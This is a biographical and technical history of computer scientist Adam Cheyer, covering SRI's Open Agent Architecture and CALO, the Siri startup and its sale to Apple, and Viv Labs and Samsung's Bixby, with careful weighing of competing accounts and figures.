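# Adam Cheyer: from SRI International to Siri, Viv Labs and GamePlanner.AI

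## Education and research at SRI International

Adam Cheyer (born about 1966) is an American computer scientist who builds intelligent assistants, software that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language. He co-founded Siri Inc., which developed the assistant that Apple put on the iPhone, and later Viv Labs, which Samsung bought in 2016. He spent most of his early career at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, where he helped to design the Open Agent Architecture and was chief architect of CALO, an assistant project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA.

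His posts, in order:

- After 1988: Bull, the French computer maker (his first job)
- 1993 to about 1999: SRI International, latterly as senior scientist and co-director of its Computer Human Interaction Center
- About 2000: Verticalnet, vice-president of engineering
- Early 2000s: Dejima, vice-president of engineering
- By 2005, to about 2007: SRI International again, program director and chief architect of CALO
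- 2007: Siri Inc., co-founder
- From about 2007: Change.org, member of the founding team, and Genetic Finance (later Sentient Technologies), founder
- 2010 to 2012: Apple, a director of engineering in the iPhone group
- From 2012: Viv Labs, co-founder, and then Samsung after the sale
- Until 2023: GamePlanner.AI, co-founder with Siamak Hodjat
- From 2023: Airbnb, which bought GamePlanner.AI; vice-president of AI Experience by May 2024

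### From logic programming to the assistant idea

Cheyer earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Brandeis University in 1988 and a master's in computer science and artificial intelligence at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1993. He gives particular credit to a Brandeis course on logic programming, a style in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for values that make a query true. If the facts include manager(bill, ann), meaning Bill's manager is Ann, then the query manager(bill, M) returns M = ann. Cheyer and his colleagues later used Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, as the basis for the language in which their programs exchanged requests.

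SRI, a nonprofit that does contract research, began in 1946 as the Stanford Research Institute and separated from Stanford University in 1970. Cheyer says he began working on assistants when he arrived there in 1993. The idea was that a person should be able to state a task by speech, handwriting or typing, on any available device, and the software would work out which programs to use. Before networks spread, programs and their data were mostly stored on one desktop machine, and users had to learn each program's commands separately.

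An application programming interface (API) is a defined way for one program to call another's functions, for example to book a table. A domain is a subject area that an assistant can handle, such as restaurants or films. A software agent is a program that acts for a user or another program, often in cooperation with other agents.

In *Agents, Open Agent Architecture, and Open Hyperdocument System*, a talk he gave at Stanford in 2000, Cheyer listed other meanings of "agent" in the field: code that moves from machine to machine, robots that react to surprises, programs that pool the opinions of many users, and the animated characters in Microsoft's office software. He was interested in communities of agents that come and go and share work. He criticized ordinary distributed software as inflexible because the programmer of the calling program must write code to find the right service and call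 it. In his alternative, "delegated computing", the caller describes the task in whatever level of detail suits it, and the community of agents works out how to do it.

### How the Open Agent Architecture worked

Philip Cohen, Cheyer and two colleagues presented the design in March 1994 in the paper *An Open Agent Architecture*. *The Open Agent Architecture* (Martin, Cheyer and Moran, 1999) described the system after several years of use at SRI. The explanation below of how the system works is based on a patent by Cheyer, Martin and colleagues, *Extensible software-based architecture for communication and cooperation within and between communities*, which extends an application from January 1999.

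When an agent starts, it registers with a central program, the facilitator, by sending a list of the services it can provide. SRI's team called each entry a "solvable". It has a goal (a logical expression that stands for the service), parameters, and permissions that determine which other agents may use it. A mail agent might register solvables for sending a message, testing whether a message on some subject has arrived, and displaying a message on screen. Agents also register vocabulary. In SRI's office system, the database agent registers the noun "boss" and links it to the concept "manager", so users can then use either word in a sentence.

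Agents send requests in a shared language, the Interagent Communication Language (ICL), which extends Prolog. An agent calls a single library procedure, oaa_Solve, either to read data or to trigger an action. The call need not name the agent that will do the work. It can also combine several goals, using a comma for "and", a semicolon for "or" and an arrow for "if". A request to fax a document to Bill's manager becomes, roughly, manager(bill, M), fax(document, M), which means finding a value of M that satisfies the first goal and then using it in the second.

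The facilitator parses the request, breaks it into sub-goals, finds the agents that have registered matching services, and sends each sub-goal out. Some sub-goals can run in parallel, but others depend on earlier answers, as the fax depends on the manager's name. As answers come back, the facilitator combines them, sends out any further sub-goals they require, and returns the result to the requesting agent. That agent can attach advice to its request, such as the number of solutions to return or a time limit.

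The facilitator has to apply the same advice differently to the two halves of one request. It makes sense to send the manager query to every agent that might hold the answer, but sending the fax instruction to every agent with access to a fax machine would produce duplicate faxes. The facilitator never starts a task of its own.

### One request from start to finish

The office system in the patent serves a user who is away from the desk with a laptop and a telephone. The user might enter the sentence "When mail arrives for me about security, notify me immediately."

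1. The user-interface agent on the laptop sends the sentence to the facilitator.
2. The facilitator passes it to a natural-language agent for translation into ICL. The word "me" has no fixed meaning, so the natural-language agent sends out a query of its own, and the user-interface agent returns the name of the current user.
3. The translated request is a trigger, which pairs a condition (mail about security has arrived) with an action (notify the user). The facilitator installs it on the mail agent.
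4. A message about security arrives and the trigger fires. The mail agent contains code for testing the condition and needs none for the action, which goes back to the facilitator.
5. The facilitator matches the action to a notification agent. This agent combines general rules about when to use email, fax or a spoken telephone message with the user's own preferences, and in this case it selects the telephone.
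6. The calendar agent and the database agent each return a guess about where the user is, and the guesses may differ. Other agents supply the telephone number there, the user's password and an audio version of the message.
7. A telephone agent places the call, checks the user's identity through the touch-tone keys and plays the message.

Commercial mail software of the time also had rules for incoming messages, but users had to pick the action from a fixed set, such as forward, delete or archive. In this system, the action could be anything the agents on the network could do together, so nobody had to write a program that turns email into telephone calls. If a developer added a fax agent, users could ask for their mail by fax without any change to existing code.

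Mail was only one use of triggers. They could also watch the messages passing between agents, changes in stored data, or the clock.

### Limits of the design, and what SRI built with it

Every message passes through the facilitator, so a system with only one has a bottleneck and stops working if that facilitator fails. Cheyer and colleagues acknowledge both problems in the patent and offer two remedies. Developers can arrange several facilitators in a hierarchy or limit the facilitator to planning. In the second approach, the facilitator returns the plan to the requesting agent, which then deals with the other agents directly, and copies of the planner stand by in case one fails. SRI also supplied a program that monitored the agents and restarted any that failed, according to its *Open Agent Architecture (OAA) Developer's Guide*.

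Vocabulary was a harder constraint, because the facilitator can match a request to a service only if both use compatible terms. The inventors relied on ontologies, which are explicit maps of a domain's concepts, or on word lists that grew as developers added agents. Either way, people had to do the work for each domain. Martin, Cheyer and Lee (1996) wrote in *Agent Development Tools for the Open Agent Architecture* that agent-based software would not become widespread without adequate development tools, and they built a toolkit to help.

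The application closest to Cheyer's later products was a map, which he and Luc Julia described in 1995. *Multimodal User Interfaces in the Open Agent Architecture*, another 1990s paper, by Moran, Cheyer and colleagues, describes the interface behind such systems, which accepted speech, handwriting and pen gestures together. One of its five authors, Sangkyu Park, worked at ETRI, a Korean research institute. In the patent's example, a woman planning a business trip to San Francisco opens the map on her laptop to plan a free weekend. Agents fetch hotel, restaurant and sightseeing data from commercial websites. She can circle a hotel and say "show photo of this hotel", and separate agents then compete to determine which hotel she means. One uses the gesture, another uses the hotels already mentioned in the conversation, and a third uses what is visible on the screen.

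SRI reused the speech, pen and language components unchanged in systems for managing crises, controlling several robots and analysing video. By 2000 Cheyer could count more than 40 applications. This is good evidence that developers could recombine the components, but it gives little indication of how well any of the applications served people outside a laboratory.

Several people share credit for the architecture. Cohen was first author of the 1994 paper, and Martin was first author of the 1999 paper. Moran was a co-inventor and first author of the paper on the multimodal interface. Julia worked with Cheyer on the map and the video tools.

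### Verticalnet, Dejima and CALO

Cheyer had left SRI by the time of his Stanford talk. According to a biography in Ontolog Forum's *Ontolog invited Speaker Presentation* (2006), he next worked as vice-president of engineering, first at Verticalnet, which sold software to businesses, and then at Dejima, which made natural-language technology for mobile applications. He later returned to SRI for a much larger assistant project.

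CALO stands for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes", and the name plays on a Latin word for a soldier's servant. DARPA funded it from 2003 to 2008 under its Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) programme, and Cheyer later cited such public money when he argued for research funding. The agency wanted an office assistant that would improve by learning "in the wild", from daily use, without a programmer changing its code. Cheyer, Park and Giuli (2005) list its duties in *IRIS*: organising information, preparing documents, helping people deal with one another, scheduling, keeping track of tasks, and finding and allocating resources. The Open Agent Architecture had made it easy for people to add abilities to an assistant, and CALO was supposed to acquire some of its abilities by itself.

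Accounts of its size differ. SRI International's *Artificial intelligence* gives $150 million over five years and more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions, but does not make clear whether the money covers the whole PAL programme or SRI's part of it. Cheyer, Park and Giuli, writing while the work was under way, counted 250 researchers and developers from 25 universities and companies. SRI International's *75 Years of Innovation* names Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Massachusetts and the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition among the partners.

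As chief architect, Cheyer was responsible for making the many contributors' work run as one system. William Mark, a co-inventor on the patent, and Raymond Perrault led CALO at SRI. Karen Myers worked on how a user delegates tasks to the assistant, Vinay Chaudhri on its knowledge base, and Pauline Berry, Melinda Gervasio and Neil Yorke-Smith on the part that learned a user's scheduling preferences. SRI International's *How agents took computing to a new era* calls the Open Agent Architecture a foundation for CALO, so the work of Martin, Moran and Cohen also contributed to the project.

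### IRIS, the desktop where CALO was to learn

An assistant that learns from office work needs to observe it, but in 2005 most of that work was spread across programs that shared almost no data. Cheyer, Park and Giuli remark that Microsoft Outlook did not even link the email addresses in a message to the same people's entries in the contacts folder. Their answer was IRIS ("Integrate. Relate. Infer. Share."), a semantic desktop, meaning a set of office programs on top of one common store of facts about people, files, meetings and projects.

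IRIS had three layers. At the bottom, plug-ins connected the applications and reported what the user did in them. In the middle, a knowledge base stored each person, document or event once, with labelled relations between them. It could record that a project's manager presented a particular file at a particular meeting, even when the file, the calendar entry and the contact came from three unrelated programs. On top, a common interface showed all the applications in one window, with a pane for suggestions. Because the applications ran inside IRIS, the learning software received each event as it happened, such as the user opening an email or a web page, and could make suggestions while the user was still at work.

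The team wanted IRIS to be good enough for its own daily use, a principle it took from Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who demonstrated a system for collaborative writing and editing in 1968. Cheyer's 2000 talk was part of Engelbart's colloquium, and Engelbart introduced him to the Ontolog audience in 2006. To meet that standard, the team used mature software wherever it could. Email and web browsing came from Mozilla. Radar Networks, a start-up, joined CALO and contributed a fast database and parts of the interface. The calendar came from the OpenOffice project, but Cheyer and colleagues reported that it was buggy, its code was messy and they were looking for a replacement.

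### Did CALO learn?

DARPA wanted CALO's progress measured. Each year, after CALO had run alongside a user for a period, evaluators gave it 153 questions like those an administrative assistant might face, mostly about that user's working life. They tracked the scores from year to year and separated what CALO had learned on its own from what developers had built in. This distinction mattered because a hard-coded system could also have improved every year.

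*Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*, a retrospective on the project's time-management assistant, contains the first published discussion of this attempt to quantify learning and covers both positive and negative experiences. The team needed data from real use to find out whether the assistant adapted to people, but struggled to collect enough before there was a finished system to deploy. The paper's lessons include planning evaluation and deployment early, and testing the components separately as well as together.

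*Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* (2007) reports a controlled comparison involving RADAR, the other assistant in the PAL programme. Separate groups used conventional tools, RADAR with its learning switched off, or RADAR with learning. Learning improved overall performance. The finding supports DARPA's investment in learning assistants, though it doesn't measure CALO's performance.

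The US Army built PAL software into a command-and-control system and fielded it in Iraq in 2010. SRI also turned CALO research into companies, including Tempo AI, which made a smart calendar, the travel guide Desti, and Siri. Siri became independent in 2007, and its origins were later disputed.

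## Siri, from SRI spin-off to Apple product

Siri Inc. began with a problem in the telephone business. In the early 2000s, while CALO was under way, SRI managers Norman Winarsky, who ran the ventures arm, and Bill Mark, CALO's principal investigator, started an internal study of mobile services called Vanguard. Phone companies were losing income from voice calls, and sales of mobile data services were not making up the loss. In Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), Mark recalls their explanation that the services were too hard to use. A phone assistant like CALO might make them easier.

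Winarsky and Mark brought Cheyer into the planning in late 2006, and Dag Kittlaus joined in mid-2007. Kittlaus had been a general manager at Motorola, where a prototype assistant from Vanguard impressed him. He left after failing to persuade Motorola to adopt it, HuffPost reported in January 2013, and SRI took him on as an entrepreneur-in-residence. The group spent a weekend at an inn in Half Moon Bay, south of San Francisco, deciding what a company might make. Kittlaus then built a demonstration comparing how the assistant, Google and other competitors would handle the same problem, and it convinced SRI's commercialization board.

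Kittlaus became chief executive and Cheyer vice-president of engineering. Tom Gruber, the third co-founder, was chief technology officer; his 1992 definition of "ontology" is the standard one in computer science. Cheyer was reluctant to leave SRI and doubted that CALO research could support a profitable business. In *Developing artificial intelligence*, an article in the Brandeis student newspaper The Justice, he said he kept waiting for investors to throw Kittlaus out once he reached the business numbers, but they never did.

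The Bayh-Dole Act, a 1980 US law, lets nonprofits keep the rights to inventions they make with federal money. SRI could therefore license CALO software to the new company in return for a stake in it. The founders first called the project HAL, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, then Active Technologies, and finally Siri, a Scandinavian female name that Kittlaus proposed.

Menlo Ventures and Morgenthaler Ventures led both of Siri's funding rounds. The first raised $8.5 million, in October 2008 according to Xconomy or early 2008 according to HuffPost. The second raised $15.5 million in November 2009.

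### Who invented Siri?

In a 2025 interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Siri Creator*, Cheyer describes his 1993 SRI prototype as his first version of Siri. He began it before he had seen a web browser. Winarsky and Mark start the story a decade later, with CALO and Vanguard.

Cheyer's account is mostly compatible with Winarsky and Mark's. The Open Agent Architecture papers of the 1990s support Cheyer's account of the general idea. Winarsky and Mark's account explains why SRI founded a company in 2007 and why it chose the phone, which the papers don't.

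It is less clear how much of CALO went into the product. In *Siri*, a talk given three weeks after the app's release, Cheyer and Gruber (2010) described Siri as "born out of" CALO, and SRI International says it founded the company to bring CALO technology to market. But Winarsky told Xconomy that SRI had licensed only a small part of CALO's intellectual property to Siri. Alex Rudnicky, who led part of the CALO work at Carnegie Mellon, said in the university's *Tracing Siri's DNA to Carnegie Mellon* (2011) that it was hard to claim "any bit of code in Siri", though the CALO discussions may have shown SRI that such a product was possible.

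Cheyer and Didier Guzzoni, a Swiss engineer who became Siri's chief scientist, applied for a patent on "active ontologies", the technique at the centre of the app, on 8 September 2006. This was before the date Winarsky gives for Cheyer joining the planning. Apple now owns the patent, *Method and apparatus for building an intelligent automated assistant* (Cheyer and Guzzoni, 2014). Guzzoni developed the method in his doctoral thesis at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute in Lausanne, published as *Active* (Guzzoni, 2008).

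An earlier paper, *Modeling Human-Agent Interaction with Active Ontologies* (Guzzoni, Baur and Cheyer, 2007), acknowledges funding from SRI and a Swiss research programme and does not mention DARPA money. It also treats CALO partly as a warning. CALO's components used eleven programming languages, and Guzzoni, Baur and Cheyer considered the system too complex for any single developer to build on. They intended their own toolset, Active, to be simple enough for one person. CALO therefore seems to have contributed more experience than code to this part of Siri.

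Babak Hodjat was the main inventor of the system developed at Dejima, Cheyer's former employer. Each agent in the system represented a function, such as a radio's volume control, and claimed the part of a command it could handle. In Kyushu University's *Developer of the Natural Language Interface behind Apple's Siri* (2024), Hodjat says that the original Siri used this system as its language-understanding component. Tech Brew (2024) credits him only with technology that "paved the way" for Siri.

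The documents support the milder version. Active ontologies also let separate elements compete to interpret words, and Cheyer had inside knowledge of Dejima's work, so some influence is likely. But agents in SRI's map system were already competing to interpret phrases in the 1990s, and Guzzoni and his co-authors cite the Open Agent Architecture and CALO, not Dejima. The startup's patent on the assistant, *Intelligent automated assistant* (Kittlaus, Brigham and colleagues, 2012), does not list Hodjat among its eight inventors. The documents show no sign of borrowed code, though they don't rule it out.

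### How the app understood a request

Cheyer's favourite illustration of the problem is the sentence "Book a four-star restaurant in Boston", which he used at a May 2025 event recorded in Freethink's *Siri co-founder*. People understand it at once, but a computer loaded with millions of words, business names and place names finds several meanings for almost every word. "Book" can mean to reserve, a thing to read or a US city. "Star" is also the name of a city, and 13 places are called Boston.

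Traditional language software was designed to settle such questions by identifying the subject, verb and object. Active could do that too, but Guzzoni and his co-authors preferred to start from an ontology, a map of the concepts in a domain. An ordinary ontology only records facts such as that a restaurant has a cuisine, a price range and an address. In an active ontology, each concept also has rules that run when words arrive.

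The concepts form a tree. Those at the tips, which the paper calls sensors, rate how likely each incoming word is to be the kind of thing they look for. Some check a list of known names and others look for a pattern. In the paper's example of an assistant that schedules meetings, one rule treats the word after "about" as the meeting's topic, and another turns "tomorrow morning" into a date and time.

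The sensors pass their results up the tree to two kinds of node. A gathering node combines several pieces into one object, such as a meeting with people, a topic, a place and a date. A selection node picks the highest-rated of several alternatives. The top of the tree produces a structured command with an overall rating.

The method would work roughly like this on Cheyer's sentence. A restaurant-booking node could use every important word, with "book" as the action, "four-star" as the rating, "restaurant" as the type of place and "Boston" as the location. A node for buying books could use only "book", so it should get a lower rating and lose. The tree alone can't determine which Boston the user means, so the program needs other information, such as the phone's location, or has to ask.

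The links in the tree specify which details a command must have. If the developer has marked a meeting's place as mandatory and the user doesn't name one, the assistant asks for it. The nodes also keep their contents between sentences, so the user can add "and john smith" without repeating the rest of the request. Gruber (2010), in *Big Think Small Screen*, a talk from the week before the app's release, showed the same behavior in Siri. He asked what was happening nearby that weekend and then said only "How about San Francisco?"

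The map also helped with unclear speech. In HuffPost's example, "closest coffee shop" might sound like "closest call Felicia" in a noisy room. An assistant built to find places can favour "coffee shop" because "closest" usually describes a place.

### From a command to a booking

The founders called Siri a "do engine", meant to complete the user's task rather than return links to follow up, as a search engine does. To do this, it had to call other companies' services through their APIs. At launch it could reach 42 services, including Yelp, StubHub and Rotten Tomatoes.

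Active had a broker for choosing services, based on the same idea as the facilitator in the Open Agent Architecture. For an action such as sending a message, the broker could call providers in turn until one succeeded. For a search, it could call them all at once and merge the answers.

In one demonstration, Gruber told Siri, "I'd like a romantic place for Italian food near my office." The answer combined information from eight services, including Citysearch, Yelp, Google Maps and OpenTable. To merge the results, Siri had to recognise entries for the same restaurant even when databases described it differently. In another demonstration, Gruber said "Take me drunk I'm home", and Siri offered to send a taxi.

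Almost all of this happened on remote servers. The phone recorded the user's voice, supplied its location and displayed the results. Speech recognition came from Nuance, another SRI spin-off, and Siri's data on films helped it to recognise film titles. When a test user said "tell my husband I'll be late", Siri mishandled the request, and Gruber warned the audience that both the speech recognition and the language understanding were often wrong.

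### Typing, tapping and talking

According to Winarsky, the founders had expected to launch with text only. But speech recognition improved sooner than they had planned, and the iPhone 3GS, released in June 2009, had the processing power and wireless speed to make it practical. The finished app accepted typing, tapping and talking as roughly equal ways to make a request.

Cheyer says Siri combined menus with speech because some users knew what it could do and others didn't. Someone who has never used an assistant can't tell from a microphone button what it can do, so beginners could tap through a menu of subjects such as restaurants or films and see which requests each allowed. People who already knew that Siri could book a French restaurant for tomorrow night would just ask, because speech, which Cheyer calls "an expert modality", was the fastest way to enter a request they were sure of.

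Users could also type requests with the help of what the company called semantic autocomplete. Someone looking for a romantic comedy might type "ro" and see "romantic comedy" appear, along with rodeos and tea rooms. The list showed her that Siri also covered rodeos, and once she had picked romantic comedies, it suggested ways to continue, such as naming an actor. A search engine's autocomplete suggests what other people have often asked, but Siri's suggestions came from a model of what the supported domains allowed, as Gruber explains in *Intelligent UI*. They therefore steered users towards requests the app could handle.

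Cheyer's boldest claim for the app is that it completed 95% of users' tasks, and he doubts any voice assistant since has matched it. The figure is his own, and he gives no sample, period or definition of a completed task. It could be right, because the design's menus and suggestions would have kept many users away from requests that were bound to fail, but it fits poorly with Gruber's warning about errors.

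The closest independent figure is for Apple's later version of Siri. The investment bank Piper Jaffray tested it in December 2012 and found that it understood 91% of queries and answered 77% correctly, HuffPost reported. The bank raised Siri's grade from D to C. Cheyer's figure measures something else, and for a different product, so the test can't confirm or refute it.

### Commissions, not advertisements

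The startup planned to take a commission whenever a user bought something through Siri. In *Secrets of Siri*, a history for the Computer History Museum, Weber contrasts this with search advertising, where a hotel pays for the chance to attract a customer. A hotel could pay Siri much more for an actual booking, since the customer was certain to come.

This gave the company a reason to care whether tasks got finished, but it could also have given it a reason to favour whichever business paid most. HuffPost raised a similar worry about assistants that carry advertising, asking whether one would send a user with a heart condition to a steakhouse that had bought ads. The model was never tested for long, because Apple bought the company within three months of the app's release.

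### The sale to Apple

Siri appeared in Apple's App Store on 4 February 2010 as a free app for the iPhone 3GS. Two or three weeks later Steve Jobs called the office and invited the founders to his house the next day, where they talked for three hours. Jobs and Scott Forstall, the head of Apple's mobile software, had been interested in speech interfaces for some time, and Kittlaus later heard that Jobs thought the founders had "cracked" the problem.

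At that first meeting Cheyer argued that voice would not replace the screen or the keyboard. His rule was that people should touch what is on the screen and use voice to ask for anything else. Cheyer told The Justice that he also gave Jobs a condition for any sale, saying the founders had no interest in selling if Siri was going to be "a feature hidden away". Neither this remark nor HuffPost's detailed account, which quotes Kittlaus at length, mentions the founders turning down Apple's first offer, though that story has become part of Siri's history.

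In autumn 2009 Verizon signed a deal to make Siri a default app on its Android phones. Verizon had already made commercials when Apple insisted on keeping Siri for its own devices and cancelled the deal.

News of the sale came out on 28 April 2010. Apple did not disclose the price. A Business Insider report cited by The Justice estimated it at $100 million to $200 million, Weber's history at about $200 million, and HuffPost at $150 million to $250 million. All of the startup's employees, about two dozen people, moved to Apple. Xconomy's reporter asked Winarsky whether $150 million of public research money had ended up inside one company. He replied that such sales were how the system should work, since consumers would now pay for further development and SRI still owned most of CALO's technology.

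### What Apple kept and what it dropped

Cheyer led Siri's server-side engineering and artificial intelligence at Apple. Siri launched again with the iPhone 4S on 4 October 2011, the day before Jobs died. By then the team had prepared it for millions of users and several languages, and connected it to about a dozen of Apple's own tools, such as the calendar and email. They had also given Siri a voice; the original app had replied only in writing.

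Apple had also disconnected most of the outside services. Restaurant booking, one of the app's main attractions, did not return until 2012. Apple removed typing because Jobs wanted a voice-only interface. Cheyer argued with Jobs about this but lost. Apple also removed the screen of sample questions, while advertising Siri with the slogan "Your wish is its command".

Cheyer most regrets the loss of the third-party ecosystem, which would have let any company add its service to Siri. He says he and Jobs had agreed on it before the launch. The plan followed the example of the iPhone, which came out with about 15 Apple apps and opened to outside developers a year later. Siri would start with built-in functions such as timers, weather and maps, and then open up. Cheyer says the plan "got left on the cutting room floor" after Jobs died.

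The evidence for an agreement is Cheyer's own account, given some 14 years later, of a conversation with a man who cannot confirm it. The ambition is better supported, as HuffPost reported in 2013 that Siri's developers had wanted any web service with an API to be able to join, potentially hundreds of thousands of them.

The delay may also have had causes other than Jobs's death. Industry insiders told HuffPost that a small startup could strike deals with dozens of services far more easily than Apple, whose every partnership required lawyers and long negotiations. Apple also had to adapt Siri for nearly 100 countries. In Purtill's *A Siri creator is surprised by how much Siri still can't do*, Winarsky adds that the founders meant to begin with travel and entertainment, get those right and then expand, whereas Apple offered help in every area of life at once.

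### Slow progress and departures

Users soon found the limits of Apple's Siri. *Siri in Practice* (Healy, 2011) describes a test from its first weeks, using a calendar entry that read "Kieran volunteers at school". Siri started a web search when asked "When do I volunteer at school?" and listed 11 nearby schools when asked "When does Kieran volunteer at school?". Only the stilted question "When is 'Kieran volunteers at school'?" worked.

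Cheyer thinks failures like these shaped how people used Siri for years. If someone asks how many hairs a grasshopper has on its leg and the assistant looks for restaurants called Grasshopper, the user feels stupid even though the software is at fault. After a few such failures, people stick to one or two commands they trust, such as setting a timer, and never discover the rest. People familiar with the early app similarly told HuffPost that Apple's design hid what Siri could do and promised too much. They may well have been Cheyer's former colleagues, so it is hard to count this as independent support.

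Gary Morgenthaler, who had invested in the startup, also said in the same article that he was disappointed by how slowly the original vision was reaching the market. Seven years after the iPhone launch, Winarsky told Purtill that Siri still had an imperfect grasp of users' preferences and was poor at anticipating what they wanted. He acknowledged that serving up to a billion people made hard problems harder. In 2024, Hodjat said that Siri had fallen behind rivals such as Amazon's Alexa, although he thought Apple's new AI plans had improved its position.

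Much of the original leadership had left Apple by the end of 2012. Kittlaus left three weeks after the iPhone launch. Luc Julia, Cheyer's collaborator on the SRI map, replaced Kittlaus as head of Siri and stayed ten months. Apple dismissed Forstall in 2012, and by January 2013 Gruber was the only co-founder still at the company.

Cheyer resigned in June 2012, citing personal reasons. He told The Justice that Siri was "absolutely just scratching the surface of what is possible". Later that year he and Kittlaus were building another assistant, and their plan included outside developers from the start.

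## Viv Labs, Change.org, Sentient and GamePlanner.AI

Cheyer, Kittlaus and Chris Brigham, one of the inventors on Siri's patent, founded Viv Labs in 2012. They first called it Six Five Labs, and six and five are VI and V in Roman numerals. eWeek traces the name Viv to the Latin root for "live". The founders wanted any business to be able to add its services to their assistant, the part of the Siri plan that Apple had dropped.

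### How Viv wrote a program for each request

Siri's developers had to prepare every domain themselves. The Viv team wanted software that could combine services when a user asked for something, even if nobody had planned the combination. Steven Levy, who profiled the company for Wired in August 2014, gave an example in a radio interview, KAZU's *Meet Viv, A More Complex Siri* (2014). A user who wants to buy a cheap bottle of wine that goes well with lasagna, on the way to a brother's house, needs an answer that no single service can provide.

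Gabel, Brigham and Cheyer (2017) explain the method in *Dynamically evolving cognitive architecture system based on training by third-party developers*, a patent they applied for in 2014. Outside developers describe their services in terms of concepts and actions. A concept is a type of thing, such as a dish, a restaurant or a reservation. An action is one unit of work, such as looking up a recipe or booking a table, and its description states which concepts it needs and which concept it produces. Together, the concepts and actions form a network of all the ways the system can get from one kind of information to another.

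When a request arrives, language software works out what the user has supplied and what kind of result the user wants. A planner then looks for a chain of actions that leads from one to the other, matching each action's output to the next one's input. The patent's own example, "What wine goes well with chicken parmesan?", takes three actions. With the further steps that Levy describes, the plan for the lasagna request would look roughly like this:

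1. A recipe service turns "lasagna" into a list of ingredients.
2. A second service turns the ingredients into a category of food.
3. A wine guide turns the category into recommended wines.
4. The user's contacts supply the brother's address.
5. A mapping service works out the route there.
6. A business directory finds wine shops near the route.
7. The shops' stock lists show which of them have a recommended wine at a low price.

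The first three steps don't depend on the next three, so the system can run the two branches at the same time and join them at the end. The developer of the recipe service doesn't need to know that the wine guide exists.

Often more than one chain would work. The planner can choose between them based on the cost and quality of the services, the number of steps, and the system's confidence in its interpretation of the user's words. If information is missing, such as which of two brothers the user means, the program can pause to prompt the user, then continue with the answer.

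Developers also taught the system language by marking up sample sentences to show which words stood for which concept or action. The system learned from all the developers' examples together. Gabel and colleagues expected ten new services to give users far more than ten new abilities, because each service could combine with everything already in the network.

That only works if developers describe the same things in the same way. If the recipe service and the wine guide define a food category differently, they can't be chained together. SRI's Open Agent Architecture had the same problem in the 1990s, and Viv used the same remedy, a shared set of definitions.

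In an interview with Masters of Scale from around the start of 2026, Cheyer said he thought Viv was the first AI that could "code on the fly" for a user's request. This is true only in a narrow sense, because Viv assembled its programs from actions that people had already described, whereas a large language model, a model trained to predict text, can write code that nobody has prepared for it. SRI researchers had also chained actions by what they require and produce around 1970, in STRIPS, the planning program for their robot Shakey. Viv's advance was to do this in a fraction of a second with commercial services from many unrelated companies.

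### The demonstration and the sale to Samsung

Levy, who had watched the prototype handle many requests in the company's laboratory, saw two obstacles. Viv had to persuade other businesses to join, and it needed a prominent place on phones controlled by Apple and Google, which had their own assistants. The company planned to make money as Siri had, by taking a cut of each purchase.

Kittlaus gave the first public demonstration of Viv on 9 May 2016, at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in New York. He asked whether the temperature at the Golden Gate Bridge would be above 70 degrees after 5 p.m. two days later. Viv had to locate the bridge, work out the date and time, fetch a forecast and compare the temperatures. *The Makers of Siri Just Previewed 'Viv' and It's Scary Smart* (Darrow, 2016) reported that Kittlaus told the audience Viv had written a 44-step program for this in ten milliseconds.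 He then said "Send Adam 20 bucks for the drinks last night", and Viv made the payment through Venmo. The demonstration showed that the method worked on requests the company had chosen, but not how often it would work for an ordinary user.

Samsung announced in October 2016 that it would buy Viv and promised that the founders would keep running it independently (Samsung, 2016). Facebook and Google had reportedly already made offers for Viv. The price was 238.93 billion won, which VentureBeat converted to about $215 million and Axios to $209 million. Viv had about 30 employees and had raised $30 million from investors.

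### From Viv to Bixby

Samsung released the first version of its assistant, Bixby, with the Galaxy S8 phone in spring 2017. This version did not use Viv's platform. The phone went on sale in the United States before Bixby's voice feature was ready. In internal tests, the assistant had performed worse in English than in Korean, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2017). Samsung presented Bixby 2.0, which included Viv's technology, in October 2017 and released it on the Galaxy Note 9 in August 2018, nearly two years after buying the company. Samsung's support page *Galaxy Note9* credits the new version to both Viv and Samsung's own AI technology.

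Developers added outside services to Bixby as "capsules", which they built with a toolkit from the Viv team. SlashGear's *Samsung opens Bixby to developers in scalable AI platform play* describes the toolkit as a way to make apps without anticipating every possible use. Cheyer, who led product engineering and developer relations for Bixby, told VentureBeat in 2019 that the platform broke a flight booking into about 60 automatically generated steps.

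The platform also learned preferences, so developers didn't have to write code for each one. If a user asked about the weather in Boston, Bixby guessed which Boston from earlier choices. It showed the guess on a page where the user could correct it or tell Bixby to forget it. Someone who asked for a ride could choose among several companies and, according to Samsung, make one the default for later requests. The same capsule was supposed to run on a watch, a phone, a television or a refrigerator.

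Cheyer said people mostly used other assistants for their built-in functions, even though outside developers had added tens of thousands more. His long-term plan to beat those assistants was to send most of Bixby's traffic and business to outside companies. Samsung had also promised him to put Bixby on other manufacturers' devices.

In the same interview, though, Cheyer acknowledged that requests were "still mostly Capsule-specific". Bixby therefore largely lacked the ability that had made Viv distinctive in 2014, which was to combine services from several developers to handle requests like the lasagna one. Cheyer said the program generator was ready for such requests but the language side was not yet.

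Ask's *Getting Chatty With Bixby (Samsung's Intelligent Agent)*, based on a trial of capsules at Samsung's 2019 developer conference, reported a similar limit for users. They had to name the exact service they wanted, as they did with Alexa and Google Assistant. Bixby could then handle more complex requests.

### Why Bixby did not catch on

Cheyer told Info-Tech Research Group that his team's work at Samsung had partly solved the problems he cared about most: combining speech with a screen, completing tasks, and giving outside companies a place in the system. He said it "wasn't a commercial success for various marketing reasons", but did not list them.

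He also says the technology launched on half a billion devices, which is probably too high for his time at Samsung. In November 2019, Samsung said 160 million devices had Bixby, according to VentureBeat (2020). Its figure of more than 500 million referred to the "Bixby-ready" products it sold each year, including those that were only compatible with the assistant.

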